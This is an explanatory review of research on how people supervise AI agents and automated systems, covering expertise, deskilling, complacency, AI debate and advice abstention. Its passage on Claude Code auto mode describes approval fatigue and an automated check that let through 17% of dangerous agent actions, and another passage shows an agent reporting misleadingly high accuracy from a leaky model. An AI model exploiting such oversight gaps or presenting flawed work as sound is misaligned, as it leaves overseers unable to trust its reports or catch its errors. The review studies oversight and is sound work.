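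The model also rated how much each user seemed to know about the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating depended on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. It measured task expertise, which need not include programming skill. An accountant who has never programmed in Python would count as an expert if they told Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow and spotted a case it got wrong. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language would count as a beginner.

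Finally, the model classified sessions by whether users had achieved their goal. A successful session counted as a "verified success" only if the transcript contained firm evidence of the success, such as passing tests, saved code changes or the user's explicit confirmation.

| Result | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's actions per prompt | 5 | 12 (experts) |
| Words Claude wrote per prompt | 600 | 3,200 (experts) |
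| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

Success rates were compared between sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month and estimated value, separately for users with software jobs and other users. Intermediate users reached verified success at least 13 percentage points more often than novices, and greater expertise added no more than about 5 points beyond that. A working knowledge of the task may therefore be enough to direct an agent fairly well.

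In sessions that changed code, people in software jobs reached verified success only slightly more often than people in other jobs (34% versus 29%). But users set their own goals, so people outside software may have succeeded almost as often because they attempted simpler programs.

The difference in actions per prompt shrank when Anthropic accounted for the kind and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the version of Claude. Each step up the expertise scale was then associated with 9% more actions. Four steps compound to about 41% more, compared with the 140% difference in the table (12 actions versus 5). Most of the gap in the table therefore seems to come from experts doing different work, or using Claude at different times or in different versions.

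### One model rated both expertise and success

The success rates fit the idea that task expertise helps people supervise agents. However, the same model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so the way a session went could have affected both ratings. Suppose two people who know equally little make the same vague request. Claude happens to get it right for the first person but makes a mistake for the second, who misdiagnoses the problem and is corrected by Claude. The second person will look less expert than the first.

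Verified success depends less on the model's judgment, but it also depends on whether people habitually leave evidence that the work succeeded. Suppose experts and novices both succeed in 80% of sessions, but experts run tests or save their changes in 40% of those successes and novices in only 20%. Verified success would then be 32% for experts and 16% for novices, close to the real figures. Anthropic similarly suggests that managers, who had the highest rate of verified success of any large occupation, may simply be more likely to tell Claude when they have got what they wanted.

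Such habits would not explain why novices were also less likely to achieve partial success. But partial success depends entirely on the model's judgment, so the first problem could affect this measure the most.

Anthropic's comparisons also did not account for how experienced users were with the tool. Some users may have looked like experts on the task because practice with Claude Code had taught them to write precise instructions. Rating expertise from the first message alone would prevent the rest of the session from affecting the rating. Comparing the same person's sessions on familiar and unfamiliar tasks would remove many of the differences in habits and practice between people.

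Even with perfect ratings of expertise, a session could count as a success when the work was wrong, because an analysis with a hidden flaw can run without errors and please the user, leaving a transcript with all the signs of success. To find out whether experts notice such flaws, researchers need a task with a flaw that the researchers already know about.

### A model that predicted its own rule

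Ma and colleagues used a task of this kind in the study mentioned earlier. The 20 professionals were data scientists, software engineers, designers and product managers at a large technology company, five of each. They had half an hour to build a model to predict which employees would leave their jobs. A software company had used the same task to assess job applicants, who had several days and no AI.

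The data described how employees spent their working time but, as noted in the instructions, did not record whether any of them had left. Participants therefore had to invent a proxy for leaving and recognize how little they could conclude from a model based on it.

When Ma and colleagues gave the agent these instructions without further guidance, it made an error called label leakage, in which the information a model uses to make a prediction already contains the answer. Suppose the agent labels everyone who works more than 50 hours a week as a leaver, then trains a model to predict who is a leaver from data that include working hours. The model can be right almost every time just by learning the 50-hour rule, so its accuracy is no evidence that it can predict who will actually resign. This is why the agent's document, which looked complete, reported accuracy of about 90% or more for its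 models.

Ma and colleagues classed eight participants as experts and 12 as novices, based on a survey about their data science skills. The survey covered years of experience and confidence, but also how often participants did such work with AI, so it partly measured experience with AI tools.

Fifteen participants, six experts and nine novices, got as far as building a model. Four of the experts (67%) and seven of the novices (78%) submitted a model with the flaw, and none of these 11 people noticed it. The groups are too small to show that experts did better, since one more expert missing the flaw would have raised the experts' figure to 83%. But the only two participants who recognized the danger were both experts and data scientists, so spotting it may take task expertise, even if that is often not enough.

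Ma and colleagues had a language model draft scores for the participants' work, and it missed the flaw too. Two researchers with data science expertise checked the 160 scores and corrected 15, mostly on the item about label leakage. This is another reason for caution about Anthropic's success rates, because Claude Sonnet 4.6, which judged success in the Claude Code sessions, was also the model behind the agent that made this error by default.

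Participants then reviewed a different analysis without AI help. It contained planted errors, and most people noticed the ones stated openly in the text. For example, 70% objected that the analysis left out employees who did not use the product it was about. Almost nobody caught errors that required comparing a claim with the numbers behind it. Nobody noticed, for instance, that the text explained what a negative correlation would mean even though the reported correlations were around −0.005, which is practically zero. People can evidently read a finished analysis attentively and still not check whether the evidence supports it.

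### Finishing the work and understanding it

After the main task, Ma and colleagues quizzed participants on what they had produced, including how the model defined a leaver and what information it used. Experts scored 51% on average and novices 22%. This difference could be due to chance, since the published averages and spreads imply a 95% interval of roughly −9 to 67 points.

Expertise did not guarantee understanding. No novice scored above 60%, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of those three had passed the work to several more agents, chose not to look at their intermediate steps, and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

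Experts also completed less of the task. Two of the eight experts produced a fully working model with example results, compared with six of the 12 novices. One novice, a senior designer, sent the agent only two prompts. In the first, they pasted in the instructions and asked for a plan, and in the second, they asked whether the result met the requirements. The designer scored zero on understanding, although their document was 100% complete. An expert data scientist scored 100% on understanding, but their document was 12.5% complete.

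The table groups participants by how they began. "Validity" measures how well the work dealt with the missing information and avoided errors such as label leakage.

| First approach | Participants | Experts among them | Completeness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted in the instructions | 9 | 3 | 82% | 51% |
| Asked the agent questions | 6 | 1 | 38% | 50% |
| Explored the data and divided up the task | 5 | 4 | 18% | 65% |

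Across the whole sample, people who kept more of the decisions for themselves understood more (a correlation of .73) but completed less (−.59). People with high understanding also scored higher on validity than people with low understanding (62% versus 51%), but this difference is smaller and could be due to chance.

The half-hour limit probably made the trade-off look sharper than it usually is. Given several days, participants who started by exploring the data might have finished, and those who finished quickly might have gone back to study the result. The scoring may also have exaggerated the trade-off, because questions about stages a participant had not reached were marked not applicable. People who had built very little could therefore get a high score for understanding by answering fewer questions.

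In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% of developers said they chose to work without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practice a skill. A participant in Ma and colleagues' study said that code is hard to follow, let alone fix, when an agent writes a lot of it at once. Doing such work by hand can make it easier to supervise an agent later, even though it may look like reluctance to delegate.

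Novices may not realize how little supervising they do. Before the session, participants rated how involved they usually were when working with AI, on a five-point scale from letting it work alone to full human involvement. The researchers later used the same scale to rate how involved participants were in the session. Novices' ratings of themselves averaged 1.08 points higher than the researchers' ratings. Seven of the 12 novices overstated their involvement, and none understated it.

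All eight experts misjudged their involvement, but three overstated it and five understated it, so their errors mostly canceled out and the average gap was only −0.12. Participants were also describing their usual work, whereas this task was new to them. A designer who closely watches an agent do design work may not know how to supervise it as closely when it is building a statistical model. But only four of the 20 participants changed their answer after the session, so most of those whose description did not match what they had just done kept to it.

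### Developers who thought AI was saving them time

Experts can also be wrong about whether delegating saves them time. In early 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%; METR, 2026), but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

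These developers knew their projects well, so they may have worked too quickly by hand to gain from delegating. But the trial included no novices, so it can't show that expertise was the reason. It also tested tools that are now long out of date.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had been in the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI than without it (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no difference, so either result could be due to chance.

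METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit of AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 10 hours without AI, and AI cuts four of them to 2 hours each but doesn't speed up the other six. AI would save 32 of the 100 hours, but if the developer kept those four tasks out, the trial's results would show no time saved.

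Later results suggest larger gains but measure them differently. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates for the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. People with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed.

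METR (2026) also had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would have taken to do the work in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR staff members. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5x to 13x. METR considers these figures a rough upper limit and expects the real productivity gain to be substantially lower.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoided the problem of held-back tasks by giving everyone the same one, which was to make a program for training an AI model run faster. It randomly assigned each participant one of two Claude models. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with the older Opus 4.6 got in eight. This is good evidence that better models help people get more done, but the study had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how much time either model saves over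 working without AI.

These METR results show that expert developers can feel 20% faster while working 19% slower, so their feeling of saving time is weak evidence that delegation is helping. None of the results compares experts with novices.

### More work per instruction, but more decisions kept

Anthropic's figures seem to show experts delegating more than novices, while Ma and colleagues found novices delegating more. Both can be true, because a user can delegate a lot of work in one instruction without delegating many decisions.

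In the employee model example, an expert might tell the agent which columns of data to use as signs that someone is about to leave, have it exclude those columns from the model's inputs, ask it to compare two methods, and tell it to report any accuracy above 90% as suspicious. The agent could then take a dozen steps without further input, but the expert would already have made the most important choices. A novice might write "build a model of who will leave" and then stop the agent every few steps to ask what it was doing. The agent would do less after each prompt, but it would still choose how to define a leaver.

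Ma and colleagues saw some experts work roughly this way. Four of the eight experts steered the method themselves and criticized the agent's work in detail, and no novice did both. Three other experts left most of the implementation to the agent and reviewed the result only superficially.

The Claude Code data neither confirm nor rule out this explanation, because Anthropic's report does not give separate figures for the share of decisions that experts and novices made. Across all sessions, Claude took more actions per prompt when users made fewer of the decisions. It averaged about 16 actions when it made over 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when users made over 80% of the execution decisions. Some experts may therefore be handing over more decisions along with more work.

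How well people know the project may matter too. One of the hands-on experts in Ma and colleagues' study said they read only summaries of the agent's work in their daily job, but start more manually when the data are unfamiliar. The data science experts were new to the study's dataset, whereas many Claude Code users were probably working on projects they already knew, where they could describe the job in one go and had a good idea of where mistakes were likely.

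The two studies also defined success differently, which may explain why experts succeeded more often in one and finished less in the other. Claude Code users chose their own goals and had no time limit, whereas Ma and colleagues required four outputs within half an hour. Someone who spent the first 20 minutes examining the data would probably have scored badly on completeness, but the same 20 minutes might have helped in a week-long project.

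Keeping more decisions helps only if the supervisor keeps the right ones, as shown by the KPMG employees who steered their AI towards worse results. In the employee task, a supervisor could have avoided label leakage while delegating nearly all the coding, by deciding what would count as leaving and which data the model must not see. A supervisor who read every line of code but left those two decisions to the agent would probably have ended up with a model that predicted the rule used to define leaving.

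## Does supervising automation weaken attention and skill?

Most of the experiments described so far treat expertise as something people already have when they start supervising. But people who supervise a machine do less of the work, which may change how well they can do it. They may stop paying attention to a task that the machine usually handles well, or they may gradually get worse at the task. These problems are easy to confuse because either one can make an expert miss the same error, but an expert who has lost the skill needs to practice again, not just pay attention.

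### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described both problems in the control rooms of automated industrial plants. She wrote that designers may automate a job because they consider the human operator unreliable, but still leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator usually has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

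Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while a beginner makes the output swing above and below the target. A once-skilled operator who has only monitored the process for years may control it like a beginner. They may also be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own misjudged correction. Operators usually take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than routine control required.

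Better automation gives operators less practice. Suppose an operator used to correct 200 faults a year by hand, and a new system corrects 99% of them. The operator now corrects only two a year, probably the hardest ones. Bainbridge therefore suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

At one automated plant, operators switched the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were present. Doing so would have kept the operators in practice, even if they simply wanted to be in control.

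Bainbridge's paper is an argument based on earlier research and industrial examples, so it does not show how quickly operators lose their skills or how often the loss of skill causes accidents.

### Monitoring a system that usually works

Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

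Attention can drift sooner when people have other things to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a computer simulation for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The share of malfunctions the system caught stayed either low or high for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

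After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose system's reliability varied. When monitoring was the only task, participants noticed failures very efficiently, and the system's reliability made no difference. So they could spot the failures, but evidently looked for them less when they also had to fly. This was not necessarily a mistake, because checking the system more would have left less time for steering and managing fuel.

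Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that complacency about automation affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not overcome it. This may be because people mostly see the automation working during ordinary practice, so they have little reason to check it more.

Approving an AI agent's actions one at a time may have a similar effect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the agent's permission requests and that, over time, they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue. Like the approval figures described earlier, the 93% alone can't prove that attention declines. Stronger evidence would be people accepting a larger share of dangerous requests after answering many harmless ones.

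In Anthropic's tests, the automated check that can replace the user's approval let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions the agent had attempted in real sessions, and blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic says switching to the check is an improvement for people who had turned off approval altogether, but arguably a step back for people who review every action carefully.

Suppose a user catches 95% of dangerous actions when they read the request and none when they don't. They would have to read about 87% of requests to do as well as the automated check. If they read only half, they would miss more than half of the dangerous actions. But the 52 test cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The automated check may be worse at catching those.

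### Colonoscopies after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera, looking for growths such as adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this rate before and after four Polish centers introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen. The software was on some days and off others, so the researchers could see how doctors performed without it after getting used to it.

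The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the centers introduced AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

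The timing makes the result hard to interpret. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, during the second period, so the centers took more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that doctors may have had less time or been more tired. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

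The patients in the second period may also have had fewer adenomas. Doctors using AI in that period found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no more than they had found without it before, although Budzyń and colleagues cite randomized trials in which AI raised the rate by about eight points on average. The AI may have made up for only part of a decline in the doctors' own performance, but a change in patients would also have lowered the second period's rates, both with and without AI. The adjustments may not have captured such a change, since the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of the patients.

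In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 Norwegian doctors perform a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimeters, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

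| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more growths while they had AI. Neither group's rate without AI changed significantly between the first and last periods. The inexperienced group appeared to keep some of its gain mostly because the mix of doctors doing the examinations changed. Three of the seven, who had found fewer growths than most of the others from the start, did few examinations in the last period. The other four doctors' rate rose from about 37% to 39%.

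Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' decline might be temporary, disappearing once doctors stop using AI. The doctors were still using it on other days, so they may have got used to waiting for its marks. If so, the Polish study shows a loss of attention more than a loss of skill.

The Norwegian results don't rule out a smaller loss, because the 95% interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. AI also did not help these doctors find more growths, so they may have relied on it too little for their skills to fade. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline after their hospital introduced it, although other changes during that time could have hidden an effect.

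Sánchez's review treats the Polish result as an early signal that needs further testing, but does not cover the Norwegian trial. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized trials. A trial that introduced AI at some randomly chosen hospitals but not others would show whether detection rates had fallen everywhere for some other reason.

### Skills people never acquire

Unlike the experienced doctors, who already had the skill, beginners who use AI from the start may never acquire it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 programmers new to Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

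The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance. They did not finish significantly faster on average, although they all completed both tasks and four of the 26 people in the other group did not. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves. The gap is worrying for supervision because a programmer who checks an AI's code needs to be able to find its errors. In Ma and colleagues' study, the participants who delegated most also understood less of what they had made, but Shen and Tamkin's study is better evidence that using AI was the cause, because it assigned participants at random.

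Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant, and sorted 24 of them into six groups.

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
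| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Participants who asked for explanations or concepts did much better on the quiz than those who left the thinking to the assistant. But participants chose their own approach, so those who were keener to learn may have asked more questions. The groups were also tiny. The quiz came right after the tasks, so the experiment does not show how much anyone would remember a month later.

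Other research supports the same conclusion but has similar problems. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI available on request, then without it again. They improved less when the AI's help had replaced their own reasoning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among those linked to the rosters of two elite contests. The paper suggests that contests that ban AI select people who use it to support their practice rather than replace it.

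An expert at one task can be a beginner at another. More than half of the participants in the Trio experiment had been programming for at least seven years, although Anthropic's summary describes them as mostly junior engineers. The more experienced participants also scored lower on average with AI than without it, since the library was new to them too. An experienced professional who uses AI may therefore keep old skills but fail to learn new ones.

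Researchers need different comparisons to detect skills that experts have lost and skills that beginners have failed to gain. For experts, they can compare unaided performance before and after a period with AI, provided that a control group shows what would have happened anyway. Beginners' scores may rise even when AI is slowing their learning. Suppose a trainee catches 40% of errors at first and 60% after a year with AI, but would have caught 75% after a year without it. Testing the trainee before and after would show the 20-point gain but not the further 15 points the trainee would have gained without AI. The Norwegian trial had no group that went without AI throughout, so it can't show whether the inexperienced doctors would have learned more without it.

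Employers may notice the problem late. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the data used to track AI adoption show much more about how people use existing skills than about whether they form new ones. A firm's work may stay good for years because its senior staff can still catch the AI's mistakes, even if its junior staff are not learning to do so. Bainbridge had a similar concern about automated plants. Their operators had once run them by hand, but later operators would have to supervise them without that experience.

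### Which skills can supervisors afford to lose?

Losing a skill is not always harmful. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, that doctors may practice one part of a task less because a reliable tool does it, and use the time for something else. A doctor who spends less effort scanning each image for growths might examine hidden folds of the bowel more carefully. They consider this unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the tool is missing, working badly or misleading.

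Someone who uses a calculator can forget how to do long division and still notice that 412 divided by 4 can't be 1,030, as long as they can estimate. In programming, Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering exact syntax will matter less as AI tools spread, but that people who check AI-written code will still need to read it, debug it and understand the concepts behind it. Their experiment measured whether people learned these skills, but not whether people who had them caught more of an AI's mistakes.

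Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring doctors' performance with and without AI separately. The results without AI would show whether a skill has faded, and that skill can still matter even when results with AI are good. Suppose software finds 90 of 100 growths and a doctor finds seven of the other ten. If the doctor's skill fades and they find four of those ten instead, the combined total falls only from 97 to 94, but the number of missed growths doubles from three to six.

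A better test would randomly assign some experts to keep practicing a skill and others to stop for long enough to get worse at it. Both groups would then check the same AI outputs, including some with known errors. If the experts who had stopped practicing caught as many errors as the others and changed no more correct answers to wrong ones, checking those outputs would not seem to require the skill. The errors would need to include the kinds the AI is likely to make, or the test could miss a skill that people need only for unusual cases.

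People may need a skill when an automated system fails, even if they don't need it to check the system's work. A clinic might be able to postpone an examination if its software fails, but pilots have to keep flying the aircraft and don't have time to relearn how.

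## What helps supervisors who know too little or trust themselves too much?

Practice can keep a supervisor's skill from fading, but it does little for people who never had the skill or who overrate their own. Supervisors who know less than the system need a way to notice its errors. Those who discount good advice need a reason to accept more of it, but anything that makes people accept more advice is risky for supervisors who already accept too much.

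### When checking is as hard as doing

People who know less than a system could still supervise it if checking an answer were easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 × 97 works. Plans for having people supervise AI systems that know more than they do usually depend on checking being easier in other kinds of work too.

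But checking an answer can take as much knowledge as producing one. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants chose between two possible answers to each question on their own, questioned a chatbot, then answered again. They knew that the chatbot was usually but not always right. The researchers had picked the questions so that the chatbot's own answer was right on three of the four.

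Participants answered 55% of the questions correctly alone and 71% after questioning the chatbot, but would have scored 75% by accepting all its answers. The published figures imply that they finally answered correctly on about 38% of the questions the chatbot got wrong, and incorrectly on about 18% of those it got right. The first rate is 2.1 times the second, but by the formula given earlier, it would have to be more than three times the second for participants to outperform the chatbot.

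Questioning the chatbot sometimes worked. Participants reached the right answer in 72 cases where the chatbot's answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the chatbot had answered wrongly when the researchers tested it beforehand but supported the right answer in the conversation. In 40 others, participants caught it contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't expose a system that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

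In a second experiment, people had more time and could look things up. Each of 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 similar questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. GPT-4 also wrote lists of points to check, which half the participants received. Experts thought that for every wrong answer, at least one point on the list was likely to lead a non-expert in the right direction. Yet participants with the lists were right 73% of the time, and those without were right 74% of the time. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so after about 16 hours of research each, participants did no better than if they had accepted every answer. They also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

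These chatbots are long out of date. Newer ones make fewer errors, but non-experts may find the remaining errors even harder to spot. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, people working with a chatbot did better than people or the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and concluded that this was probably partly because the people knew things the chatbot did not. That advantage shrinks as models improve.

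### Debates between AI systems

If a supervisor can't find the flaw in an AI system's argument, another AI system might point it out. In a debate, two systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges which is right. The method depends on lies being easier to refute than to defend. Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser assigned to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise.

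Early results were encouraging. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether human judges could answer questions about science fiction stories they had not read. The debaters had read the stories and could show the judges short quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after hearing from a single human adviser. With GPT-4 as the debater or adviser, the two methods did equally well. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debate also had an advantage when AI systems did the arguing. Judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with no help.

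The judges in these experiments lacked information more than skill, since they could not read the story but could understand a quotation from it. Someone who doesn't know contract law may not understand the quotation that settles a legal dispute. The comparison with a single adviser also makes debate look more useful than it might be in practice, because few people would use an adviser that was wrong half the time. An AI model that could read the stories in Khan and colleagues' study answered 92.5% of questions correctly, so on similar questions a person would have done better to trust it than to judge a debate. Debate is useful mainly when people have reason to think the system might mislead them.

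More recent experiments tested debate on people who could read the evidence but had mistaken beliefs or little knowledge of the subject. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half of whom accepted mainstream views about COVID-19 and half of whom were skeptical. Participants judged claims about the disease before and after questioning either two AI debaters or one AI adviser. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used little-known scientific and technical topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each participant read one short debate or questioned one adviser. About half started with a false belief about the topic.

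| Study | What judges lacked | Before and after debate | Before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Expert knowledge of COVID-19 | 63.2%, then 70.1% | 61.4%, then 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Knowledge of the topic | 41.3%, then 57.6% | 51.3%, then 48.8% |

Debate did better than a single adviser in both studies, but the larger gain, in Carro and colleagues' study, is less impressive than it looks because the judges started out wrong more often than right. Guessing at random the second time would have raised their accuracy to about 50%. The published percentages imply that there were 92 judges, and with that many, their final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than chance. Other participants read similar debates before discussing them in groups. When the researchers combined both sets of judges, 61.3% were right, which is too many to be plausibly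 due to luck. The group discussions did not improve accuracy.

Debate may help confident people less. Rahman and colleagues found that, among judges whose first answer was wrong, debate corrected 62% of those who were at most 40% confident but only 33% of those who were more than 70% confident. Debate also takes about 11 minutes per claim, so judging 100 claims would take about 18 hours and produce seven more right answers than the judges started with.

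A shorter exchange might be enough. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, 2026) tested weaker AI models as judges of code and logic problems. A single critique brought most of the benefit of a full debate, provided that the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement together. This raised the weakest AI judges' accuracy by 6.3% on average compared with debate, but lowered stronger judges' accuracy. Nobody has shown that either result applies to people. The freelancers' lists of points to check, also a kind of AI critique, brought no benefit.

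### AI that sometimes gives no advice

One option for people who reject good advice is to offer them less of it. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, asked 455 people to make eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two good options and two or three bad ones. Participants made a choice, saw an AI system's recommendation and could then change their minds. The system always recommended a good option.

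One group got advice on every decision. The other group was told that the AI would advise only when its advice would help, and saw "No advice available" for two of the middle four decisions. The researchers had actually chosen those two at random. Both groups got advice on the last two decisions, and the table shows how often they switched to the recommended option.

| Participants | Always got advice | Sometimes got no advice |
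|---|---|---|
| 115 who rated their own financial skill highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| 340 others | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall in the bottom row could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' responses is unlikely to be. Self-rated experts made up a quarter of the sample, so their rise and the others' fall nearly cancel out. A company that tried such a system on all its staff and looked only at the average might conclude that the system had no effect.

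Sometimes withholding advice seems to have kept the self-rated experts from losing interest. When their first choice was bad, those who always got advice took it 57% of the time early on but only 41% later. Among those who sometimes got none, the rate rose from 61% to 67%. This second group also reported less mental effort, which Wolczynski and colleagues believe explains the result, but they estimate that it accounts for only about two of the 15 points.

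People who always got advice may also have lost interest because some of it was pointless. For two of the middle decisions, the system recommended the other good option to those who had already chosen a good one. The researchers found no sign that people who met more disagreement accepted less advice later, but with so few self-rated experts, they could have missed a modest effect.

How people responded to missing advice depended on how skilled they thought they were, and the researchers found no sign that it depended on how accurate they were. Withholding advice may therefore suit people who overrate themselves. However, all the advice was good, so the experiment can't show whether these people would also have accepted more bad advice. Withholding advice also leaves people to decide alone, so a real system should do it where its advice is least likely to help. Letting people make small changes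 to a forecast, as described earlier, can also make them more willing to use it, and it doesn't leave them to decide alone.

### Answering first, getting feedback and reading explanations

Organizations can also ask supervisors to record their own judgment before they see the system's. Physicians deferred to AI more when they saw its recommendation before making up their minds, so answering first seems to help people who know enough to form an opinion. But it protects them only partly. In the eardrum experiment, doctors and students answered first and still gave up about half of their correct answers after wrong advice. So did Rahman and colleagues' judges when a single adviser argued against a correct answer.

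A novice's first answer may be a guess, which gives them little reason to question the system. People who overrate themselves could find an answer harder to abandon once they have written it down. In the finance experiment, self-rated experts who always got advice rejected 62% of the final recommendations, although some of those recommendations would only have replaced one good option with another. Everyone in that experiment recorded their own choice before seeing the final recommendation, so we can't tell from it whether doing so made people more stubborn.

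Answering first takes as long as doing the job without help. In the aneurysm study, a full reading before seeing the software's marks would cancel the time the software saved. For a task that takes hours, answering first would defeat the purpose of delegating. A supervisor could instead write down only the most important decisions in advance, such as how to define "leaving" in the task of predicting which employees would leave.

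Feedback on past accuracy should help people who overrate themselves, but seeing the right answers may not be enough. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a working paper updated in August 2026, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked about 3,500 US residents to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and showed them the right answer after each one. Participants got faster with practice, but their accuracy hardly changed. In the first of two experiments, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. The study had no comparison group without feedback, and participants might have been even more overconfident without it.

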